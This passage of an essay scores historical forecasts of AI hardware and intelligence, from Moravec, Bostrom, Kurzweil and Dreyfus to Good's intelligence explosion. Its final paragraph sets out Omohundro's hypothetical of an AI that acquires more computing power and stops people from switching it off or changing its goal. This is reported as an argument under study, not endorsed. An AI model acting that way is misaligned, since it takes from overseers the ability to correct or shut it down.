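Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. When playing chess, Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer with 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and one thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

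The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated an upper limit from the brain's 10¹¹ neurons, assuming that each has 5,000 synapses (connections to other neurons) carrying about 100 signals of 5 bits each per second. This comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. He thought the true figure might be much lower, since large groups of neurons often fire together and duplicate one another's work. He used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as his lower limit, so their forecasts are not independent. In 2005 he added that simulating the brain in the detail planned by the Blue Brain project, a Swiss attempt to copy brain tissue in software, would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

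The estimates run from 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁹, a difference of about 24 doublings, or 36 years if each doubling takes 18 months. They differ partly because Moravec wanted efficient programs that do the same job as groups of neurons, while Blue Brain was trying to reproduce the neurons themselves, and nobody knew which approach human-level AI would need.

### Did the hardware arrive on time?

The table compares the main hardware forecasts with what happened. Its figures for Moravec's 1998 forecast and for Kurzweil include the price of graphics cards, which most neural networks run on, but not the price of the rest of the computer.

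| Forecast | Power needed, per second | Machine | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec 1988 | 10¹³ operations | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | Right; about $6 million by 2004 |
| Moravec 1998 | 10¹⁴ operations | $1,000 computer | Before 2030 | Right or nearly right, depending on the measure |
| Waltz 1988 | 7 × 10¹⁹ bits | $20 million supercomputer | 2012 | Wrong by a factor of about 300 |
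| Bostrom 1998, lower limit | 10¹⁴ operations | Best supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | Right; 2005 |
| Bostrom 1998, upper limit | 10¹⁷ operations | Best supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | Right; 2018 |
| Kurzweil 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ operations | $4,000 computer, in 1999 dollars | 2019 | Wrong by a factor of about 200 |
| Kurzweil 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ operations | $1,000 computer | 2023 | Wrong by a factor of over 300 |

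Moravec's earliest forecasts did less well. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce 10¹² operations per second in about ten years, but nobody funded one. In a 1978 article included in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, he expected brain-equivalent hardware to be cheap within ten years. Even in 1990, $1,000 bought only a millionth of the 10¹² operations per second he had estimated.

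*Mind Children* gave different dates for computers at different prices, which may explain why people summarise its forecast differently. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* lists 2010, the book's date for a $10 million supercomputer. Moravec later recalled predicting a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030. Virginia Tech built the supercomputer before the 2010 date by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, and measured over 10 trillion operations per second.

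Moravec's 1998 forecast has held up well. NVIDIA's RTX 5080 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 for $999 and does about 56 trillion 32-bit calculations a second, just over half of Moravec's figure of 100 trillion. If each calculation counts as one instruction, the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled every 16 months on average between 1990 and 2025. Neural networks often use less precise 16-bit arithmetic, and by 2020 a $699 card could do more than 100 trillion 16-bit calculations a second.

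Growth in computing power per dollar slowed, although Moravec had thought it might speed up. A $699 card from 2017 did about 11 trillion 32-bit calculations a second, and from then until 2025 computing power per dollar took more than four years to double. If that rate continues, $1,000 will buy the 100 trillion calculations a second he specified in about 2028, just within the time he forecast.

Bostrom got both of his ranges right. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, and IBM's Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. His forecasts were about the world's fastest computers, so they didn't depend on that computing power becoming cheap. He also sensibly warned that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 2012, though his later range still proved right.

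David Waltz worked at Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of processors. In *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, Waltz (1988) estimated that $20 million worth of these machines had one four-millionth of the brain's processing power. DARPA, the American military's research agency, aimed to make computers a thousand times faster in ten years. Waltz expected that at this rate, $20 million would buy processing power equal to the brain's by 2012. The fastest computer of 2012, Titan, cost nearly $100 million and had roughly a sixtieth of the power he had estimated for the brain.

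Waltz predicted that enough memory to match the brain's capacity would not be affordable until 2017. He estimated that capacity at 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes, which would have cost $20 trillion in 1988, and the price was falling tenfold every five years. By 2017, that much fast memory still cost well over $100 million. He also predicted, correctly, that that much storage on disk would be affordable well before then.

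In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on speech and text recognition, forecast that $4,000 in 1999 dollars would buy about 20,000 trillion calculations a second in 2019. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple computer that cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion, and puts the shortfall at a factor of about 1,000, though it is closer to 1,800. The comparison is a little harsh, because graphics cards were better value. Eight cards from 2017 cost just under $6,000, about what $4,000 in 1999 was worth by 2019, and together did 90 trillion. The forecast was still 220 times higher, a gap of nearly eight doublings. At one doubling a year, it would have come true eight years late, but at the pace of 2017 to 2025 it would be over thirty years late.

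The trend in computing power was a fairly good guide for several decades, but forecasters who started with a high estimate of the brain's computing power and expected rapid growth were badly wrong about the hardware. Moravec did better than Kurzweil because his estimate was 200 times lower and he allowed about ten more years.

### Did intelligence follow?

Moravec had evidence for the assumption that software would follow advances in hardware. A computer with 1 MIPS could track a white line, 10 MIPS could follow a complicated grey patch, and 100 MIPS could follow a road. Programs for reading printed text and recognising speech had also improved as computers got faster. This suggested that slow hardware had been limiting what programmers could do.

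He used the same idea to explain why AI had been disappointing. From 1960 to 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers were stuck at about 1 MIPS because the money they had for each machine fell as fast as the price of computing. They used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Bostrom concluded that the failures of the 1970s and 1980s were weak evidence about the future, since researchers would soon have much better hardware. He repeated the point in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, writing that it was not surprising that a machine with less processing power than a cockroach had not reached human intelligence.

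This seems to be half of the explanation, and the other half is that AI researchers were writing the wrong kind of program. Moravec remembered that his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Waltz argued that programs based on hand-written rules could not be extended to common sense. A programmer might write a rule that birds can fly, then add exceptions for penguins and ostriches, but would still have missed dead birds and birds with their feet in cement, and a faster computer would not help the programmer complete the list of exceptions.

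Waltz preferred systems that learn from examples, including neural networks, and the field later moved in that direction. Bostrom also expected AI to rely on learning, but he thought the details would come from neuroscience. His "wild guess" was that scientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for this by about 2012. He doubted backpropagation, a method for training neural networks by working backwards from their errors, because it worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. Researchers later used backpropagation to train the very large networks behind today's language models, without first working out how the brain learns.

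The hardware calculation also left out the computing power needed for training. Llama 3.1, one of the models that fooled judges in the imitation game, uses roughly 8 × 10¹¹ operations to produce each word or part of a word. In principle, a machine with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second could produce more than a hundred of these a second, so his estimate is about right for running a model that can hold a convincing conversation. But Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model, which would take Moravec's machine about 12,000 years.

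Moravec predicted that large computers in factories, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would learn from big collections of data, and that manufacturers would then copy the results into millions of robots. Companies now train and sell AI models in a similar way, although a computer that powerful would have taken twelve years to train Llama.

However, he misjudged how much people would spend on AI. He thought nobody would dedicate a $20 million computer to imitating one person when millions of real people were available. Companies now spend far more than that on a single model because they can sell copies of it to millions of customers. The computing power available for $1,000 was therefore a poor guide to when AI would become capable.

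The table gives the dates for intelligence itself, with two shorter forecasts added from AI Impacts' list.

| Forecast | What was forecast | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec 1978 | Machines that think as well as people, if software kept pace | From about 1988 | Failed |
| Waltz 1988 | Human-level intelligence | Well beyond 2017 | Right so far, but with no deadline |
| Vinge 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | By 2023 | Failed |
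| Yudkowsky 1996 | A singularity | 2021 | Failed |
| Bostrom 1998 | Superhuman intelligence, as a serious possibility | By about 2033 | Open |
| Moravec 1998 | Machines that match people at every skill | By about 2048 | Open |
| Kurzweil 1999 and 2005 | Human-level AI that passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Voss 2007 | Human-level AI | By 2017, probably by 2012 | Failed |
| Legg 2009 to 2011 | Human-level AI, with even odds | 2028 | Open |

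Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, relied largely on hardware trends. He wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Nobody had created it by 2023, but his range extends to 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Singularity Institute, combined hardware growth with a simple model of computers designing faster computers and arrived at a date of 2021.

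Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur, based his forecast on software rather than hardware. He thought other researchers were making the problem unnecessarily difficult and that there were probably shortcuts. His forecast failed, which suggests that forecasting from software is no more reliable than forecasting from hardware.

Waltz made the most careful distinction between hardware and software. He thought that working out the structure of the mind, gathering the knowledge it needs and writing the software would take until well beyond 2017. Even a machine with the right structure might need twenty years to learn what an adult knows, and researchers would probably have to repeat the experiment. His caution was justified, although "well beyond 2017" is hard to prove wrong because it sets no latest date.

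Bostrom set out the case for expecting superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, in the first third of this century. But in 2008 he added that he gave it less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. If it hasn't arrived by then, the outcome will be the one he considered more likely.

Moravec compared progress in computing to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were on the peaks, which he expected to be under water within fifty years. He was right that machines would struggle longest with some things people find easy, such as physical work. But conversation was easier for machines than he thought. Language models could pass for people online while robots still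 struggled with housework.

Shane Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 is the next to come due. According to AI Impacts, he based it on what remained to be done in neuroscience and AI, so it is only loosely a hardware forecast. Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI* traces it to a blog post at the end of 2011 and reports that he still stood by it twelve years later. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* gives the same odds and year for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects "full AGI", which also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Anyone scoring the forecast in 2028 will have to decide which of these he meant in 2011.

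If human-level AI has already arrived, as some people claim, Legg's forecast was two years too late and Kurzweil's three. If it arrives in the next few years, both forecasts will still have been much closer than those of the field's founders. But judging the method only by the forecasts that are still open would be misleading, because fewer of the later forecasts have had time to fail. I. J. Good's 1970 forecast and Moravec's 1978 forecast also relied partly on cheap electronics and the number of neurons in the brain, and both failed.

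### Would the trend have held in a different history?

Extending a trend is risky when nobody understands what drives it. Armstrong and Sotala proposed testing such trends with a "counterfactual resiliency check", which involves imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. If it would not have, then the trend depends on luck, the scorer has misunderstood history, or the forecaster has made an unstated assumption.

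Armstrong and colleagues think Moore's law passes their check of whether the trend would have held if history had gone differently. They could find few plausible histories in which a technological civilisation survived but computing did not grow exponentially over the last fifty years. The growth had already continued through several changes of technology, so the loss of any one invention would probably not have stopped it. They did find one possible hidden assumption, that the trend needs a free market.

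Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns is much more ambitious, because he claimed that it explained the evolution of life, the development of technology and the growth of computing. But an asteroid or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed evolution by millions of years. The ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution, or a worse Black Death might have destroyed Europe's states before the Renaissance. Small, isolated populations can even lose technology they already have, as happened in Tasmania.

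Anyone who believes the law fixed the timing of these events has to reject much of accepted biology and history. Armstrong and colleagues could not find any evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who had endorsed the law. They concluded that it is almost certainly wrong as a scientific theory, although a version limited to modern computing passes the check for the same reasons as Moore's law.

The check helps find hidden assumptions, but passing it gives a forecast only limited support. The result depends on the scorer's judgement about which histories are plausible. It also supports only the claim that computing would have grown exponentially at some rate, whereas a forecast needs a particular rate. The slower growth in 32-bit power per dollar since 2017 is still exponential, but it would delay Kurzweil's dates by decades.

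### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* also contains the largest set of dated predictions by one person that anyone has scored systematically. Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, including everyday products, education, business and war.

Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to assess them. Each volunteer received the statements in a random order and assessed at least ten, and one assessed all 172. The researchers told the volunteers to judge whether a prediction would have been useful to someone planning in 1999, rather than whether it looked impressive afterwards. Predictions that had come true by 2011 also counted as true.

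| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

The 531 assessments average about three per statement. The two favourable verdicts make up 43% of them (Armstrong and colleagues give 42%, the sum of the rounded figures). One volunteer made a third of the assessments, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point.

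*Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's earlier account of the results, also includes a second group of volunteers, from a website called Youtopia. They were harsher than the first group, with 30% of their verdicts favourable and 57% unfavourable, but their results are less reliable because the exercise was neither blind nor randomised. Armstrong's own earlier assessment was the most favourable of the three, though only about half of his verdicts were favourable.

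When critics attacked his record, Kurzweil replied with reviews he had commissioned, which found 102 of 108 predictions correct (94%) and later 127 of 147 (86%). He added that the predictions counted as wrong were not all wrong.

Part of his defence is reasonable. A prediction that comes true a year late is still useful, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also found his predictions hard to score. For example, he wrote that people would have computers in their clothing and jewellery, and a generous scorer might accept a digital music player clipped to a shirt. The percentages are also not strictly comparable, because different people divided the text into different numbers of predictions.

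These points can't explain the whole gap. The nine volunteers had already allowed two extra years. Even if every "weakly false" and unclassified assessment counted in Kurzweil's favour, he would reach only 68%. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. Someone who believes he was right 86% of the time has little reason to change his method for later predictions.

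### What a hit rate shows

It is hard to say whether 43% is good. Armstrong and colleagues found it impressive because many of the predictions were specific. One was that people would harvest unused computing power over the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. Most predictions this detailed would be false if made at random.

But a list can also contain easy predictions. For the later scoring, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was, and gave "People will breath oxygen" as an example of a true one. This makes scoring simpler, but a forecaster could score 100% without knowing anything about technology.

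Measuring Kurzweil's skill would require a baseline for the same statements, such as probabilities that other technologists gave them in 1999. Nobody collected such probabilities at the time, and anyone asked now would know what had happened. So the 43% shows that he greatly overestimated his accuracy, but it doesn't show whether he predicted better than other well-informed people.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% of the verdicts were true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false (the total is 101% because of rounding). The share of true or weakly true verdicts was 24%, down from 43% in the earlier exercise.

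Some of the fall in accuracy may come from stricter scoring, because the 2009 predictions had two extra years to come true and the 2019 ones did not. The longer horizon probably explains more of it. The five statements that the volunteers unanimously judged false were all about virtual reality or lifelike remote communication, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that the other person could seem to be in the room. Related predictions tend to fail together, so 105 statements provide less evidence than 105 independent forecasts would.

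The best-scoring prediction was that a human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong defended this as less obvious in 1999 than it seems now, since many people then expected utopian changes, but anyone who predicted no change would also have been right. The second-best prediction was more impressive. Kurzweil predicted that people would protect their privacy with almost unbreakable encryption, but that privacy would remain a major issue because databases would record nearly everything they did.

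Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and meetings would be online in 2019. The pandemic moved them online a few months after that deadline, but the volunteers assessing his predictions had instructions to ignore this change. That was the right decision, because the change came from a virus rather than from the technological progress his theory described.

In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues took the accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 as support for his model of exponential growth in computing, and advised readers to trust the model more than his judgement. The results for 2019 weaken that advice, because the hardware fell far short of the figure he predicted and many of the predicted products failed even where suitable hardware existed.

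### The bet on 2029

Kurzweil's most important open prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet him $10,000 that none would, with the winnings going to charity. Kapor argued that a machine without a human body and human experiences would have trouble passing for a person. AI Impacts notes that Kapor was so vague about timing that it isn't clear whether he thought human-level AI would ever exist.

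The bet's rules are much stricter than those of Turing's five-minute test. Three judges each interview the computer and three human rivals, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and also do well enough when the judges rank all four by how human they seem. The 2025 experiments used chats of five or fifteen minutes, so they are encouraging for Kurzweil but do not settle the bet, which runs until the end of 2029.

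## Predictions about what machines could not do and how they would behave

Kurzweil's bet with Kapor has a deadline and written rules, but many well-known claims about AI have neither. Some people argued that computers would never do certain things, and others that intelligent machines would behave in certain ways. Assessing these claims requires checking the argument as well as the conclusion, because a forecaster can be right by luck.

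### Dreyfus's case against the AI of the 1960s

Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher at MIT with no training in computing. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate Newell and Simon's research. His scathing report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. He later expanded the argument into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

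He began with the field's record, in which programs tended to succeed early on simple tasks, their makers became optimistic, and then progress stalled. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw announced a chess program in 1958, and in October 1960 it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Herbert Gelernter's program proved some theorems in geometry, and in 1960 he wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. None was doing so by 1963. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation in the ten years after the first mechanical dictionary, but programs still could not choose the right meaning of a word from its context.

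Dreyfus thought progress had stalled because people rely on abilities that programs lacked. One was fringe consciousness, his term for a vague awareness of things outside the centre of attention. He quoted a chess player thinking aloud, who noticed that an enemy rook was undefended and only then started working through moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so the player could hardly have found the rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders. Dreyfus concluded that the player had taken in the whole board and "zeroed in" on the interesting part before "counting out" the moves, while programs could only count out.

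People can also tell what is essential in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that solved logic problems by first making a simplified plan. To make this work, they had sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus pointed out that the sorting was the part that took insight, and that the programmers had done it before the program started.

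The third ability Dreyfus described was tolerance of ambiguity, which he illustrated with an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a machine translation researcher. A boy is looking for his toy box, and the text continues, "The box was in the pen." Any reader knows that this is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A computer would need information about the usual sizes of boxes and pens, and Bar-Hillel called the idea of giving it a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical". Dreyfus added that even a computer with all the facts could never search such a huge list for the relevant one.

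He then divided intelligent activities into four areas and said how far digital computers could get in each. This is the most testable part of his argument.

| Area | Dreyfus's examples | His forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Mechanical dictionaries, mazes solved by trial and error | Computers can do it | Right |
| Simple formal tasks | Noughts and crosses, checkers, reading a typed page | Computers can do it | Right |
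| Complex formal tasks | Chess, Go, difficult proofs | Computers can do it only to a small extent | Wrong; computers have beaten the best players at both games |
| Informal everyday tasks | Riddles, translation, recognising distorted patterns | No digital computer can do it | Wrong for language and images; still open for much physical work |

Dreyfus wrote at one point that the slowdown suggested "the boundary may be near". Twenty pages later he dropped the "may" and added that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion. In between, he argued that a boundary must exist, but he did not show how close it was.

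### What he got right and wrong

Dreyfus was right about most of the programs of his day. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions "astoundingly prescient" and say he was often right for the right reasons, particularly about ambiguity. Nobody ever wrote enough rules to translate general text well.

In chess, his near boundary lasted about two years. He wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, but in 1967 Mac Hack was playing like a club player, and it beat Dreyfus himself. Deep Blue later defeated Kasparov mainly by counting out moves, which Dreyfus had thought could never be enough for chess. He was right that people don't play this way, but a machine that searches fast enough doesn't have to play like a person. (Some later programs do something closer to zeroing in. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, used a neural network to pick out promising moves,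 and examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as the conventional program it beat.)

Translation and image recognition needed more than faster computers. They improved when researchers stopped writing rules and trained neural networks on examples. Dreyfus came close to this answer. He wrote that the only way to make a computer translate was to program it to learn about the world, and he noted that people learn informal tasks from examples instead of rules. But he believed that learning a language required the same abilities that programs lacked, so he did not think learning could solve the problem. Language models can now identify which kind of pen is meant, although nobody gave them a list of sizes.

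In a later essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrasted a school of AI based on logic and problem solving with one based on statistics and learning. Dreyfus's 1965 arguments are much stronger against the logic school. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with that school's methods. If so, a good deal of his case would be defensible.

This reading is generous to Dreyfus. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, but dismissed the idea because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long. He concluded that researchers should look in the long run to "non-digital automata", whereas today's language models run on digital chips.

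Dreyfus made the same mistake about the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines appear to have different lengths because of the arrowheads at their ends. He wrote that a machine scanning the figure point by point would find the lines equal. In 2013 Astrid Zeman and colleagues reported that a computer model of object recognition misjudged the lines much as people do.

In the teaching slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) revisited the areas that Dreyfus had described as stagnant: game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Wollowski credits neural networks with outperforming people in all of them except problem solving. This claim is debatable for translation, where skilled human translators still catch machines' errors, and the mathematical results of 2026 make problem solving a much weaker exception.

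### Could an outsider have known in 1965?

Historians disagree about Dreyfus. Pamela McCorduck's history left Muehlhauser with the impression that Dreyfus argued poorly, misunderstood the field and deserved to be ignored. Daniel Crevier credits Dreyfus with accurate and perceptive comments, and suggests that researchers might have acted on some of them much earlier if he had been less aggressive. Muehlhauser expected to agree with Dreyfus's critics, because he doubted that a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Heidegger would have much to say about computers, but he changed his mind after reading Dreyfus's original text. He also found that AI researchers had hardly responded to it, and had often misrepresented it when they did.

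Papert (1968) wrote a long, angry response to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft MIT memo. He complained that Dreyfus relied almost entirely on early experiments that had appeared in anthologies. For chess, Dreyfus's latest evidence was the 1960 defeat of a program that its makers had not finished debugging. Papert also complained that Dreyfus tended to assume a problem had no solution if one method failed. Dreyfus wrote, for example, as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry.

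Papert's best objection to Dreyfus was that even if the tasks were too much for the computers of the 1950s, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage them. Dreyfus never considered this, and Papert joked that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Papert turned out to be right about chess, which computers played much better as their capacity grew.

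Papert was less convincing when he denied that the field had stalled. He compared AI with aviation, where the pioneers built whole aeroplanes but later engineers worked on specialised problems, which an amateur could mistake for stagnation. This is a fair description of how a science matures, but good general translation was still almost half a century away when he wrote, so an amateur had some reason to think that work on translation had stalled.

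Even so, readers in 1965 had good reasons to ignore Dreyfus. Armstrong and colleagues point out that he had no relevant expertise, contradicted people who did, and relied mainly on his own judgement. He clearly knew the research, and many of his claims were testable, but they don't think this was enough to justify trusting him, since outsiders who contradict experts are usually wrong. Muehlhauser adds that long-range forecasting had more prestige in the 1950s and 60s than it does now, and that much of the research on how badly experts forecast came later.

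Readers could learn something from Dreyfus without settling the philosophical argument. Gelernter's forecast for 1963 had failed, and so had a 1957 promise that a machine would read a whole printed page within two years. Bar-Hillel collected failed forecasts like these, but the best estimate he reported in 1959 for a reliable print reader, five years, was also wrong. An outsider could have checked all of these in 1965 and added some years to the field's other forecasts. None of the failures showed that computers were close to a permanent limit, so it was reasonable to conclude that Dreyfus had described the past well but had much less evidence about the future.

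### Taube and Shannon

Mortimer Taube, a librarian, published a book against AI in 1961. He thought Gödel's first incompleteness theorem ruled out machine intelligence. The theorem shows that any consistent system of formal rules powerful enough for basic arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Muehlhauser, who stopped reading the book after four chapters, objects that if human brains can be intelligent without violating the theorem, machines might be able to do the same. Taube never seems to answer this objection. He also seemed to argue that machines cannot learn, while admitting that some programs had learned to play checkers.

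Taube and Dreyfus both expected machine translation to be difficult, and for decades they were right. Taube said it required intuition, which computers could not have. Dreyfus explained which sentences would cause trouble and what a program would need to know to translate them. His explanation was much more useful than Taube's to anyone deciding whether to fund translation research, even though he drew too strong a conclusion from it.

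The philosopher J. R. Lucas also used Gödel's theorem in 1961 to argue that machines could not match the mind. Armstrong and colleagues find that his argument tacitly assumes a real computer program resembles a perfect reasoner that can instantly prove everything that follows from its rules. Real programs have limited time and make mistakes, as people do. They therefore extract a much weaker testable prediction from Lucas, that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AIs. Self-reference has not been one of the main obstacles so far.

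Claude Shannon's remarks at a 1961 panel have aged better than Dreyfus's or Taube's arguments. He described a chart on which a friend had arranged scientists by how closely they thought computers resembled brains. The friend had placed people who saw computers as glorified slide rules on the far right and Shannon "a little left of center".

Shannon agreed that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain exactly. But the imitation might be very slow, and it would require a complete description of the brain, which nobody could give. He also saw large differences between brains and the computers of the time. A single wrong connection could stop a computer from working properly, while a brain could survive the failure of many parts. A computer did one small operation at a time, while many neurons were active at once. He concluded that pattern recognition and translation "may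 require a different type of computer than any we have today".

Dreyfus quoted this passage and said that only Shannon seemed to understand the scale of the problem. But by his conclusion he had dropped Shannon's "may" and was citing him for the view that such machines must be entirely different from digital computers. Shannon's caution turned out to be justified. Modern chips carry out many operations at once, as his comparison with the brain suggested, but they are still digital, and programmers create the brain-like part in software. Shannon was similarly careful in 1963, when he wrote that first-rate translation would need some primitive notion of meaning and might take "some time and significant innovation". This was close to Dreyfus's diagnosis, but Shannon did not claim that digital computers could never do it.

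### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with written instructions. People outside send in questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He follows the instructions to choose which symbols to send back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that nobody in the room understands Chinese, and that a computer running the same program would not understand it either.

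In his Chinese room thought experiment, Searle assumes that the program performs perfectly, so he makes no prediction about what machines can do. A language model that answers questions in fluent Chinese is therefore not evidence for or against his argument. The argument also depends on intuitions that some philosophers reject, such as the idea that a man following instructions is a good model of a running program.

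Armstrong and colleagues extract three predictions from the intuitions and side arguments in Searle's paper. One is that the symbolic AI of the time would not succeed, because its designers mistook labels for understanding. For example, SHRDLU, a program from around 1970, could respond sensibly when asked to pick up a big red block, but it could not apply the concepts outside its small simulated world. Armstrong and colleagues count this prediction as correct, and researchers did largely move away from symbolic AI. But programs that relied on hand-written rules were also hard to extend, so their decline only loosely supports Searle's explanation.

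Armstrong and colleagues also predict on Searle's behalf that philosophical progress on the gap between symbols and meaning may help people design better AIs. They count this as correct too, again citing the move away from symbolic AI. This seems too generous, because the move shows that the old approach had failed, but not that philosophers helped to find the new one. Language models came much more from better training methods, more text and more computing power than from philosophy. The word "may" also makes the prediction almost impossible to get wrong.

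Their final prediction compares two teams trying to build a machine that passes the Turing test. One programs ordinary computers, and the other uses brain cells or brain-like components. If brains understand and programs don't, and if understanding is hard to fake, the second team should be more likely to pass first. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues thought it was too early to judge this prediction.

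If the three-party experiments of 2025 count as passing, ordinary computers passed before brain-like hardware did. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 run on mass-produced digital chips. They are neural networks, whose design loosely imitates the brain, but that hardly supports Searle's side, because he denied that even a program simulating the firing of real neurons would understand anything. The comparison was not fair, though. The prediction assumed that everything else was equal, and companies have spent far more on digital chips than anyone has spent on brain-like hardware.

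Armstrong and colleagues themselves added the assumption that understanding is hard to fake, and it is the weakest part of the prediction. If Searle is right that programs understand nothing, the 2025 experiments show that a program can fake understanding in conversation for at least five minutes.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good's dates for an ultraintelligent machine were wrong, but the argument he is now best known for doesn't include a date. He argued in 1965 that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He had described the process more concretely in 1962, when he wrote that once people had a machine equal to a baby Newton, they would educate it,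 teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine.

This is a conditional claim, so the missed dates don't count against it. The first step is true almost by definition. The explosion isn't, because it depends on how much each machine speeds up the design of the next. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor, every new machine is better than the last by the same proportion, and each design takes a fraction q of the time of the one before. If q is less than 1, the time needed for all the designs together is

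2 + 2q + 2q² + … = 2 ÷ (1 − q) years

Suppose the first improvement takes two years and each later one takes q times as long as the one before. If q is ½, an endless series of improvements would, in theory, fit into four years. If q is 1, a better machine appears every two years indefinitely, and if q is greater than 1, progress slows down. Good's argument doesn't establish the value of q. Better designers would work faster, but they would presumably make the easiest improvements first, and experiments and chip factories would still take time.

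Nobody can test the whole claim until a machine meets Good's definition, which is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, but people can already check whether existing AI helps to improve AI. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses its Gemini language models to write and test programs, had found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the training time by 1%. This is a small example of the feedback Good described, far short of an intelligence explosion.

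Larger claims about AI speeding up research need careful measurement. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers on software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to what newer ones can do. The programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to be cautious when AI developers estimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

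Even an accurate figure for the share of research that AI does can mislead. Suppose AI does three quarters of the work instantly, and people do the remaining quarter at their usual pace. Research would go four times as fast, and a better AI would speed it up further only by taking over some of that quarter. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines to do nearly all the work, including whatever turns out to be hardest to automate.

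### Omohundro's AI drives

In a 2008 paper on "AI drives", Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AIs with very different goals would end up behaving in some of the same ways, even if nobody had programmed them to. One of his examples is a superintelligent computer whose only goal is to play chess well. It would have reason to improve its own program and get more computing power, because both would help it win. It would also have reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, because in either case it would win fewer games.

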